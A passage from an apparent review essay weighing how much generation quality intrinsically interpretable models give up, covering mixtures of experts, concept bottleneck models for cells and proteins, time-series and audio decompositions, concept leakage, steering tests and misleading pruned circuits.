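$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015} .$$

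Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of $8^{0.015}$, or about 3%. To cancel this, the layers have to become $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as wide.

Korznikov and colleagues' main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with 8 active. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe what activated a neuron and then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

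This penalty is far smaller than the one for sparse weights, but the constraint is also weaker. It doesn't apply to attention, and every neuron can still read from the whole hidden state. The program also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts reduces the compute a wide layer needs by dividing it into smaller networks, called experts, and using only a few for each token. A router selects which ones. If each expert processes one kind of content, its activity may be easy to interpret.

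Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. Storing so many separately would take too much memory, so they built each one from two halves, with 512 versions of either half: $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$. They trained ordinary models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the better of two ways of dividing the experts:

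| Parameters, ordinary model | Parameters, Monet | No examples in prompt, ordinary | No examples in prompt, Monet | Five examples, ordinary | Five examples, Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet loses 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points despite having slightly more parameters. Park and colleagues compare this with a post-hoc method, in which they replaced part of each layer's output in Google's Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Average accuracy fell from 57.1% to 47.3%. The comparison is a little unfair, because people can inspect an autoencoder's features while the original model still produces the output.

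It is less certain that Monet is more interpretable. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on records of chess games, where the position on the board shows what a model ought to represent. They then measured how well the board could be reconstructed from each model's internal features. An ordinary dense model scored 0.61, Monet scored 0.48 or 0.53 depending on how it divided the experts, and SoLU scored 0.34. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't specialise independently because each expert shares its halves with others. They were testing a rival to their own design, and they used small models and a single kind of data. But Park and colleagues' evidence that Monet is interpretable is mostly examples of what individual experts respond to.

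Yang and colleagues' design, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. Its neurons output exactly zero for negative inputs, and its router gives priority to experts in which few neurons will be active. On chess, zeroing negative inputs cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised the reconstruction score from 0.73 to 0.83. The new router added another 0.01 to the score.

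For text, they report perplexity on web pages:

| Model | Small version | Medium version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, dense | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| MoE-X | 19.4 | 14.8 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2, but it uses about 50% more parameters per token and stores many more. Compared with Switch, the matched baseline, the small version of MoE-X is 6% worse and the medium version is 4% better. Across all four text collections, MoE-X loses five of eight comparisons with Switch. So its interpretability seems to have little effect on quality.

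Even ordinary mixtures of experts are more readable than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studied twelve models and found that a classifier that saw only one neuron could often detect a concept almost perfectly in a mixture of experts, while in dense models it usually needed many neurons. The effect was clearer in models that used fewer experts at once. Developers adopt mixtures of experts because they perform better for the same computation, so they gain this readability without lowering quality. But neurons with one clear meaning are only part of an explanation, and the connections between them remain dense.

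## Is the cost smaller where the data's structure is known?

Sparse weights constrain a network in the same way whatever data it learns from, but in some fields scientists already know part of how the data arise. A violin string vibrates at whole-number multiples of its pitch, electricity use follows a daily cycle, and a protein's charge depends on its amino acids. Building a true rule of this kind into a model adds no approximation error and leaves the model less to learn from examples. Interpretable structure might then leave output quality unchanged, or even improve it. Experiments with cells, time series, sound and proteins mostly support this idea, but few compare well-matched models.

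### Linear decoders for single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, and most entries are zero. Biologists think many genes work in groups, called gene programs, whose activity rises and falls together. Latent Dirichlet allocation makes a similar assumption about words.

A widely used black box for such tables is scVI, a VAE whose decoder is a neural network. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, kept its encoder but replaced the decoder's network with a linear function. The expression of gene $g$ then depends on the sum

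$$\sum_d z_d\, w_{gd} ,$$

where $z_d$ is one of the cell's hidden variables and $w_{gd}$ is a fixed weight. A person can read from the weights which genes go with each variable. In a model of 125,775 cells from mouse embryos, one variable tracked two genes that are important in the epiblast, the tissue that becomes the embryo. Another tracked the globin genes of developing red blood cells.

The original scVI reconstructed the cells more accurately than the version with a linear decoder. Svensson and colleagues say the loss in accuracy is small, but they show it only in a chart. They also tried hidden variables that are positive and add up to 1, like a topic mixture, which made it easier to assign cells to gene programs but increased the error further.

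A linear decoder can't use a single hidden variable to represent a gene that is active early and late in development but not in between, because increasing the variable always pushes the sum in the same direction. A neural decoder doesn't have this restriction.

Later models were designed to keep the readable link to genes with fewer restrictions. In the topic model scETM (2021), that link is still linear. siVAE (2023) learns a second set of hidden variables that describes genes instead of cells, and a nonlinear network combines the two sets. It is strictly more expressive than scETM or the linear version of scVI, so its approximation error can't be higher. But its output also depends on the nonlinear network, whose effect a person can't read from the gene variables alone.

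### Editing a cell

The newest of these cell models has a concept bottleneck. In *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built it to predict what a particular cell would look like after a treatment it never received. Their encoder represents a cell as known concepts, such as its type and drug dose, plus 128 unknown factors. To edit the cell, they change the treatment concept, keep everything else fixed and decode the result.

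The training loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, as Steerling-8B's does, to keep the treatment out of the unknown factors. Concept-based image generators use cosine similarity instead, which requires both parts to have the same length. Guide Labs' *single cell concept bottleneck generative models* explains that the unknown part of a cell has to hold far more than the known part, so shrinking it to match would harm quality.

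The model assumes that the unknown factors are statistically independent of the concepts. This assumption is reasonable for a treatment, because the experimenters decide which cells receive it. It is less accurate for cell types, since some hidden traits occur in only one type.

Nobody can measure the same cell with and without a treatment. Andersson and colleagues therefore left the treated cells of one subtype out of training, edited untreated cells of that subtype, and compared the edited cells with the real treated ones. Their score is the distance between these two groups divided by the distance from the real treated cells to the most similar population in the training data. A score below 1 means editing works better than copying that population.

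The matched baseline is a conditional VAE with the same backbone and training settings, which receives the concepts as labels and has no concept layer. The table gives scores for blood cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal. It also includes flow-matching models with and without the concept VAE's variables as input:

| Cell type | Conditional VAE | Concept VAE | Flow matching, labels only | Flow matching with concept VAE |
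|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cells | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| CD4 T cells | 1.37 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| CD8 T cells | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Dendritic cells | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Natural killer cells | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| FCGR3A monocytes | 9.06 | 1.85 | 2.19 | 1.21 |
| CD14 monocytes | 6.45 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.17 |

The concept VAE beat its matched baseline on six of these seven cell types, often by a wide margin. It also did better on all three types of liver cell in a second dataset. In a third dataset, with 86 immune signals, the conditional VAE was slightly better on three of the four responses in the main comparison. With flow matching added to both, the concept version was significantly better across all 1,479 combinations of cell type and signal.

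The concept VAE was built for editing, so editing tests may favor it. But it also reconstructed unedited cells more accurately than the conditional VAE or an ordinary VAE.

Removing the covariance penalty, which separates known from unknown factors, raised the average score from 0.60 to 3.68 (lower is better). Replacing it with the older cosine penalty gave 3.78. The term that keeps the concepts readable therefore also makes the edits about six times as accurate. It seems to separate the factors well, because a linear classifier could barely detect the treatment from the unknown factors (an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). However, both the classifier and the penalty would miss nonlinear traces of the treatment.

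The evidence is weaker for another feature of the design, the extra connections that give the decoder the concepts again at every layer. Andersson and colleagues say their ablation confirms that these connections are needed. The connections helped on most subtypes, but the average score was slightly better without them, at 0.56. Most of the difference comes from natural killer cells, where removing the connections improved the score from 0.92 to 0.17.

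Simulated cells allow a stricter test because the correct edit is known for every cell. On the basic simulated dataset, flow matching had a mean squared error of 0.0025 with the concept VAE and 0.0031 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The concept VAE alone had an error of 0.039, no better than an older method without concepts, so good edits of individual cells depended on the flow-matching model. Increasing the number of concepts from 5 to 250 raised the concept VAE's error by only about 1%.

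In one application, the researchers studied liver cells called stellate cells, some of which respond to a toxic dioxin. They removed every responding stellate cell from the training data, then edited cells that had received a low dose by raising the dose concept and changing five concepts for signalling pathways. The edited cells closely resembled real responders, with a score of 0.68. However, the prediction relied partly on data from real responders, because the new pathway values were their averages. Guide Labs also warns that the pathways may not cause the response, and treats the result as a hypothesis for laboratory testing.

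### Trend, season and remainder

Statisticians have long described time series as a slow trend, repeating seasonal patterns and a remainder. In *TimeVAE*, Desai, Freeman and colleagues (2021) built a VAE whose decoder can include interpretable layers for polynomial trends and seasonal patterns. They report that its generated data were at least as useful as data from other leading models for training a model to predict the next step. The interpretable layers are optional, though, and *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems* (2024) used the version without them. TimeVAE's overall results therefore don't show how much the layers reduce generation quality.

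Yuan and Qiao (2024), in *Diffusion-TS*, did measure this. Their diffusion model uses a transformer to predict the clean series from a noisy one, and its decoder expresses the prediction as a sum:

$$\hat x_j = \underbrace{\text{trend}_j}_{\text{low-degree polynomial}} + \underbrace{\sum_i s_{i,j}}_{\text{strongest frequencies}} + \underbrace{R_j}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

For the seasonal part, each decoder layer uses a Fourier transform to split the signal into waves of different frequencies and keeps only the $K$ strongest.

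$K$ determines how restrictive this is. With 24 hourly measurements and $K = 3$, the seasonal part can represent a smooth daily cycle exactly, because the cycle needs only one frequency. A single one-hour spike spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so three of them capture at most a quarter (6/24) of it. The trend or the remainder must supply the rest.

To test the decomposition, Yuan and Qiao trained the model with and without it on six datasets. The discriminative score is 0 if a classifier can't tell generated series from real ones and 0.5 if it always can. Context-FID is a version of FID for time series. Lower is better for both:

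| Dataset | Discriminative, with parts | Discriminative, without | Context-FID, with parts | Context-FID, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Google share prices | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.147 | 0.181 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| Simulated physics | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Household energy use | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 |
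| Simulated brain scans | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.105 | 0.149 |

Removing the readable decomposition made every score in the table worse. Most of the differences are within the reported error margins, but those for the brain scans exceed them, as do the Context-FID differences for sine waves and simulated physics. On a measure of how well the model reproduces correlations between variables, the brain scans came out slightly better without the decomposition (1.34 compared with 1.41), but this difference is within the margins. The decomposition clearly improved quality on some datasets and did not clearly reduce it on any. Part of the improvement may come from the additional parameters in the readable layers.

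Most surprisingly, the decomposition didn't hurt quality on share prices, even though five weeks of daily prices have no obvious season. This is probably because the remainder can represent whatever the waves miss. The flexible part of the network also matters more than the readable part on some data. When Yuan and Qiao replaced the transformer with a simpler convolutional network, Context-FID on household energy use rose from 0.089 to 0.496. On the brain scans, the simpler network did slightly better than the transformer.

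The readable parts find the right components when the data contains them. On 2,000 artificial series made from a known trend and seasonal pattern, the model recovered both and left a remainder close to zero. For real data, the published plots combine the seasonal part and the remainder in one curve, so it is hard to judge how much of the series the readable parts explain.

In the same study, TimeVAE did much worse than the diffusion model. On household energy use data, a classifier could almost always tell TimeVAE's output from real data, with a discriminative score of 0.499. Since both models can include trends and seasonal patterns, the gap probably reflects the difference between VAEs and diffusion models, as it did for images.

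### Oscillators instead of a waveform network

Many audio models generate a sound wave directly, sample by sample or in blocks. In MIDI-DDSP, the music model from the first section, a network controls a synthesizer instead. Engel and colleagues introduced this method, differentiable digital signal processing (DDSP), in 2020, with a synthesizer made of oscillators, filtered noise and an artificial room echo. The synthesizer is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how each setting affects the error in the finished sound. Training can therefore compare the output with the target sound, and nobody has to supply the correct settings. *Real-time Timbre Remapping with Differentiable DSP* (2024) notes that this suits the complicated relation between settings and what people hear.

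For a note with pitch $f_0$, the oscillators produce

$$\sum_{k} A_k(t)\, \sin\!\left(2\pi k \int_0^t f_0(s)\, ds\right),$$

where $A_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th harmonic. A person can read the pitch and the strengths, and can change one while keeping the other. A musician can also take the pitch and loudness from a recording of one instrument and play them with the harmonics of another.

Such a model needs little data because the settings its network produces change slowly. A 440 Hz tone sampled 16,000 times a second goes through a full cycle about every 36 samples, and a network that generates the waveform directly has to learn to keep all these cycles aligned. In DDSP the oscillators keep them aligned automatically, so the network only has to learn how the instrument's tone changes with pitch and loudness. A few minutes of a solo instrument contain many examples of that. The network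 doesn't have fewer numbers to produce, since MIDI-DDSP's network produces 127 settings 250 times a second, or 31,750 numbers for every 16,000 audio samples.

*FM Tone Transfer with Envelope Learning* (2023) reports that models using the synthesizer can also run in real time on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip.

The formula has only one pitch, however, so the original synthesizer suits instruments that play one harmonic note at a time. Suppose a violinist plays two notes together, at 440 and 550 Hz. With $f_0 = 440$, the oscillators can produce 440, 880 and 1,320 Hz but not 550. Setting $f_0$ to 110 would include both notes, as the fourth and fifth harmonics. But this would reduce both quality and interpretability, because 60 harmonics would then reach only 6,600 Hz, cutting off the highest overtones, and $f_0$ would no longer be the pitch of either note.

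Bells and drums don't fit the formula either. The noise signal can fill in some of what is missing, but it can't replace a steady tone.

Researchers have responded by changing the synthesizer or by adding a black box. *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* lists many later variants, including a modal synthesizer (2022) that suits struck objects because its oscillators can have unrelated frequencies. *NaturalL2S* (2025) generates speech from silent video of a speaker's lips. It uses DDSP to make a periodic signal and a noisy one, then feeds both into a neural waveform generator. Its output sounds more natural than that of many earlier systems, but the final sound now comes from a black box. The pitch is still readable, but it no longer fully determines what a listener hears.

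### Proteins with calculable properties

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn to generate it. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden amino acids. Each model maps a summary of the whole protein to 718 named concepts, and an "unknown" vector at each position carries the information the concepts leave out. A single linear layer then predicts the amino acid from both.

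Most of the concepts are database annotations, such as the protein's function or the species it comes from. Another 14 are calculated from the sequence. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of three amino acids (F, W and Y) in the chain. The calculated values are correct by definition and need no human labels, which makes proteins a favourable case for a concept bottleneck.

The linear layer also suits many of these concepts, because choosing one more phenylalanine (F) always raises aromaticity. In the smallest model, all three aromatic amino acids have high weights for aromaticity, and acidic amino acids have negative weights for electric charge. Molecular weight is an exception. Tryptophan (W) is the heaviest amino acid, yet the model gives it a negative weight for this concept. Ismail and colleagues suspect a bias in the data. A protein's molecular weight depends mainly on its length,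 which doesn't change when one amino acid replaces another.

They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. The two conditional models use the same training data as the concept model but receive the concepts as input, and one of them also learns to predict them. LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein models without concepts:

| Model | Receives the true concepts? | 24 million | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
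|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER | No | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | No | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Conditional | Yes | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Conditional, also predicts concepts | Yes | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't compromise performance, but their results are mixed. The concept model is far better than LBSTER at 24 million parameters, but at 150 million it is about 0.07 nats worse than LBSTER and 0.20 nats worse than the better conditional model. The two largest versions beat ESM2, but ESM2 isn't a matched baseline because other researchers trained it with a different recipe. The test is also narrow, since it contains only antibodies while the training data cover all kinds of proteins.

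The conditional models have an unfair advantage in this test. Suppose a chain has 100 amino acids, 25 of them are hidden, and 6 of the visible ones are aromatic. A conditional model is given the true aromaticity, 0.08, which is enough to determine that exactly 2 of the hidden ones are aromatic. The concept model has to estimate the aromaticity from the visible part.

To prevent concept leakage, Ismail and colleagues trained the model's last layer on the correct concept values instead of the model's own predictions. The layer therefore learned to rely on values that are unavailable during testing, which could explain part of the gap at 150 million parameters.

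The gain in control is clearer. The researchers hid 5% of a protein's amino acids, set one of the 14 calculable concepts to a high or low value, and had the model fill in the hidden amino acids. The property changed in the intended direction almost every time, and on average about three times as much as with the conditional models. When they changed two properties in turn, both changed in the intended direction in 94% of cases, 34 percentage points more than with the next best model.

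Part of this advantage over the simpler conditional model comes from which amino acids were hidden. That model hid them at random, while the other two hid those with the most influence on the property. In a separate test of the concept model, hiding the most influential amino acids instead of random ones was enough alone to double the effect. The conditional model that also predicts concepts hid the most influential ones too, so this choice doesn't explain the concept model's advantage over it. Larger concept models had better perplexity than the smallest one but no better control.

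In a more practical test, the concept model redesigned siltuximab, an antibody drug, to make it less water-repellent. The model came second to LaMBO-2, which was trained specifically for that property, and its proteins remained realistic.

### When the assumption is false

Most of these models have a flexible part, such as a cell's unknown factors or the remainder of a time series, which can make up for a false assumption as a residual channel does. Ismail and colleagues think protein models need the flexible part and expect unacceptable losses without it, though they didn't train such a version. The linear cell decoder and the original DDSP synthesizer have much less of this flexibility, so the decoder's quality depends directly on whether genes combine linearly, and the synthesizer's on whether a sound has one pitch.

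A flexible part doesn't always help. In the interferon experiment, every version of the concept model scored above 1 on CD14 monocytes, so copying the most similar known population would have worked better. Flow matching with labels alone scored 0.39. One subtype had only nine untreated cells to edit, but the concept VAE also failed on the other subtype, which had 2,764.

Andersson and colleagues point out that some cell types overlap in this dataset. A simple classifier confused the two kinds of monocyte 7% of the time, compared with less than 3% for most other pairs. The flow-matching model used the same labels, so faulty labels can't be the whole explanation. But unlike the concept VAE, it didn't have to make the rest of the cell independent of its label, a requirement that may be wrong for cells whose types overlap.

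## Is the interpretability that was paid for real?

Researchers have measured lost generation quality more carefully than gained interpretability. A design can do well on automatic interpretability scores even if its concepts encode information that their names don't describe, or its explanations cover only the last step of the computation. The gain also depends on how interpretable ordinary models already are, which recent work suggests many researchers underestimated.

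### Concept leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show how extra information gets into a named concept variable (concept leakage). They trained one network to output the probabilities that a digit is a 4 and that it is a 5, and a second network to predict from these two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image and the true labels would have allowed only guessing. The second network was still right 69% of the time.

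The second network could do this because the probabilities were never exactly zero. Suppose the first network gives an image of a 9 a 2% probability of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, but gives an image of a 0 only 0.01%. Both values mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the second network can learn that the higher one usually belongs to an odd digit. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first network without any information about odd and even digits, so the final task did not cause the leak.

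Leakage is worse when a concept is missing from the list. In another experiment, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined a label, which was positive if at least two of them were. A model with variables for only two of the concepts should do badly whenever those two disagree, which happens half the time. The best possible AUC from the true values of those two is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because its two variables had also encoded the third concept. Adding an unlabelled variable didn't solve the problem, because it didn't consistently learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones. As a result, the explanations overstated the importance of one concept.

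These were classifiers, but most concept-based generators also have an incomplete list of concepts and an unlabelled channel. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning from concept labels. One remedy it lists is a side channel from the image to the label, which reduces leakage by letting information openly bypass the concepts.

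Steerling-8B's concept activations can take any value between 0 and 1, so they can leak too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. A user could correctly predict the effect of changing that variable from the model's numbers, but would be misled by its name. Their main protection is substituting the correct labels during training, a practice they phased out in the last 150 billion tokens. None of their four interpretability metrics would reveal a leak between two known concepts. A direct test would be to try predicting one concept's label from another concept's activation, as Mahinpei and colleagues did.

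A concept's name can also leave out part of its effect. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to keep the model from writing about that subject, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The vector had been making those words less likely, which its name doesn't suggest. The researchers now subtract it only from the words it promotes.

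The human study can't detect leakage, because it tested the concept library and not the model. Nine people looked at words typical of the training passages tagged with a concept and tried to name what the words had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Some concepts are therefore hard to recognise even from the text that defines them.

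### A readable last layer above an opaque network

Another objection concerns everything below the concept module. One online critic of Guide Labs described Steerling-8B as basically an ordinary diffusion model whose final hidden states pass through a sparse autoencoder. The critic argued that training the autoencoder on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

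Madsen and colleagues accept that most of the network remains opaque. They use "inherent interpretability" to mean a guarantee for particular questions, not a claim about every neuron or attention head. They answer the causal objection by arguing that the concepts are part of the computation. Each logit splits exactly into contributions from the concepts, and a person can intervene through the same variables. If "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 3 to the logit for "olive", removing it lowers that logit by exactly 3.

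This is correct as long as the residual stays fixed. A program that recomputed the residual after the change would restore the 3. Exactness also isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful, since it would hold for random concepts too.

The guarantee covers only the computation from the final hidden state onward. It doesn't cover why the backbone activated "Mediterranean cuisine", which is what a person needs to know for many errors. If the model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the explanation might list "diplomatic history" and "peace treaties", because nearly all the model's named concepts are topics. Those concepts would be just as active if the year were right.

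Madsen and colleagues offer two other ways to trace an output, but neither is exact. To find the influential words in a prompt, they move each token's vector in small steps from the mask vector to its real value and add up the effect on the logit. A mask is a good stand-in for missing information because the model saw masks throughout training, though it never saw the vectors in between. This method gives each token a score but doesn't show what the layers did with the token. To find related training data, they search for passages with similar representations, which they call a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

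### Steering tests

If a concept means what its name says, strengthening it should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues don't do this by raising the concept's activation in the module. They scale the concept's vector to unit length, which gives $e_c$, and add it to the hidden states of masked tokens at every layer $l$ from a chosen one onward:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c .$$

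The strength $\gamma$ is set separately for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any logit is always the same. The vector also passes through some of the backbone's layers, so the exact split can't predict its full effect, and the test covers part of the network that the split doesn't explain.

They steered towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, generating 128 tokens each time from a fixed prompt. Another language model rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt:

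| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. Most of the difference in quality came from the prompt improving the text, perhaps by giving the model something to write about. Steering lowered quality by only 0.136 compared with no steering.

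The more serious problem was that about a third of the less common concepts never activated. The module uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to represent its effect on the output, and nothing in pretraining forces the two to match. For the concepts that never activated, adding the vector for a concept's effect did not make its detector respond.

Mid-training, which covered the last 150 billion tokens, included the four short phases of steering practice. One loss rewarded the detector for responding to the added vector, and another rewarded words typical of the concept. Both scores rose, but the harmonic mean was still slightly below the one for prompting the earlier model. The comparison doesn't include a prompting score for the later model, which may also have become better at following prompts.

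The practice seems to explain little of the rise in concept presence, since the model in the smaller ablation scored almost as high after further training without it. Practice also makes the test less informative about meaning, because it trains the model directly to produce the words a judge would look for.

Averaging each score across texts before taking the harmonic mean hides many failures. Suppose one text is about the concept but incoherent, scoring 2 and 0, and another is fluent but off the subject, scoring 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is also 1, although neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged, the result after mid-training was 0.963 instead of 1.148.

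Even perfect steering would show only what a concept does when someone adds it, not that the same concept shaped the text the model writes without steering.

### Circuits that look right and mislead

Weight-sparse models have no named variables, so explaining them depends on finding the right circuit. The usual method prunes as many nodes as possible while leaving a circuit that can still do the task. Drori, who replicated the OpenAI work on children's stories, showed in February 2026 that the resulting circuit can misdescribe the model even when it is small and readable.

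Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model is given a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on stories would not teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. Pruning can apparently create a behaviour through the selection of which nodes to remove.

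Drori also compared the same components before and after pruning. One attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the complete model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The pruned circuit worked only because its remaining nodes responded to nothing but names. Another node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the complete model.

The clearest evidence comes from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The complete model must have used something like the first rule, because it still chose the right pronoun about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times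 from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits performed well enough to keep. Many of these used the second rule, since they gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation. Pruning weakens the signals, and normalisation then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can seem to do what normally takes many. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. The change made them generalise better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a full solution.

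The results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse weights. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their averages, which gives larger circuits that Drori thinks may be more faithful. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested lists predicted a mistake that the full model made. But circuit size is the main evidence that sparse weights improve interpretability, and a method that rewards small circuits can produce misleading ones. A comparison between sparse and dense models would be more convincing if it included only circuits that predict the full model's behaviour on new kinds of input.

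Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model. They wrote their rules for when a weight matters using one sample of text and then tested them on others. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
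| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, rules explained about three times as many weights in the best sparse model as in the dense ones. On the strictest test, the ratio rose to at least ten, because most of the rules for dense weights had fitted chance patterns in the sample. In the sparse models, the rules worked best for the most important weights, about a quarter of which passed the strictest test.

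Most of the rules check for a particular token, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. None of the rules could express a condition such as "inside an open string", although the circuit for closing quotation marks depends on that condition. The method may therefore miss weights that have a clear but more complicated role. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

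Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. That is true only if we count the weights that are zero, which are trivially explained because they have no effect.

### Can people use the variables?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could work with a model's hidden variables. Participants see a target image and try to make a second image match it by moving sliders, one for each variable. The second image changes as soon as a slider moves. Participants can match the images quickly if they have worked out that one slider controls size and another rotation, but they have to experiment if the variables are tangled. For artificial data, the images had to agree by 90%, and participants could skip a target after 30 seconds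 of trying.

Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets, one of simple shapes and one of curves made from a straight line and a wave. For each they compared a hand-built model with one variable per true factor, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which compresses data without the VAE's pressure towards a simple distribution. Fifteen online workers tried all three models on each dataset:

| Model | Shapes: targets matched | Shapes: difficulty (1 to 7) | Curves: targets matched | Curves: difficulty (1 to 7) |
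|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 75% | 4.2 | 83% | 4.0 |
| VAE | 51% | 6.4 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 34% | 5.9 |

Disentanglement scores ranked the three models in the same order as the share of targets participants matched, but were worse at predicting how hard people found the models to use. On one common measure, the VAE scored about the same on both datasets, but people found it nearly as hard as the autoencoder on shapes and as easy as the hand-built model on curves. Comments from participants who thought aloud suggest a reason. On curves, one slider clearly controlled the slope and another the height. On shapes, two sliders each moved the object diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position, which one participant found confusing.

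Sixty other workers took a more conventional test: they saw examples and guessed whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high. This test didn't reliably separate good models from bad ones. On curves, people who saw example images were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the hand-built model. Participants in the think-aloud study admitted that they matched pictures by eye without trying to understand the variables. Studies in which people only match or rate examples, including many tests of topics and concept names, may have the same weakness.

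To test models of real handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues recruited another 105 online workers and ten students who thought aloud. They concluded that methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models of real data easier to understand. The online results probably understate the differences between models, because the analysis left out anyone who matched none of the seven targets. That rule and other exclusions removed 58% of the people who tried the hardest model and 12% of those who tried a model trained with digit labels.

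Disentanglement scores are a fair guide to large differences between models, at least for simple images. But they require data whose underlying factors are known, so researchers can't compute them for most photographs or for text, where a human test would be most useful.

### How readable are ordinary models?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that ordinary neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had introduced because neurons seemed too tangled. This questions the belief behind many intrinsic designs that an ordinary network's neurons are mostly unreadable. In one example, a model had to name the capital of a city's state. Small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. Studying neurons directly needs no additional training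 and does not reduce generation quality. However, the paper acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

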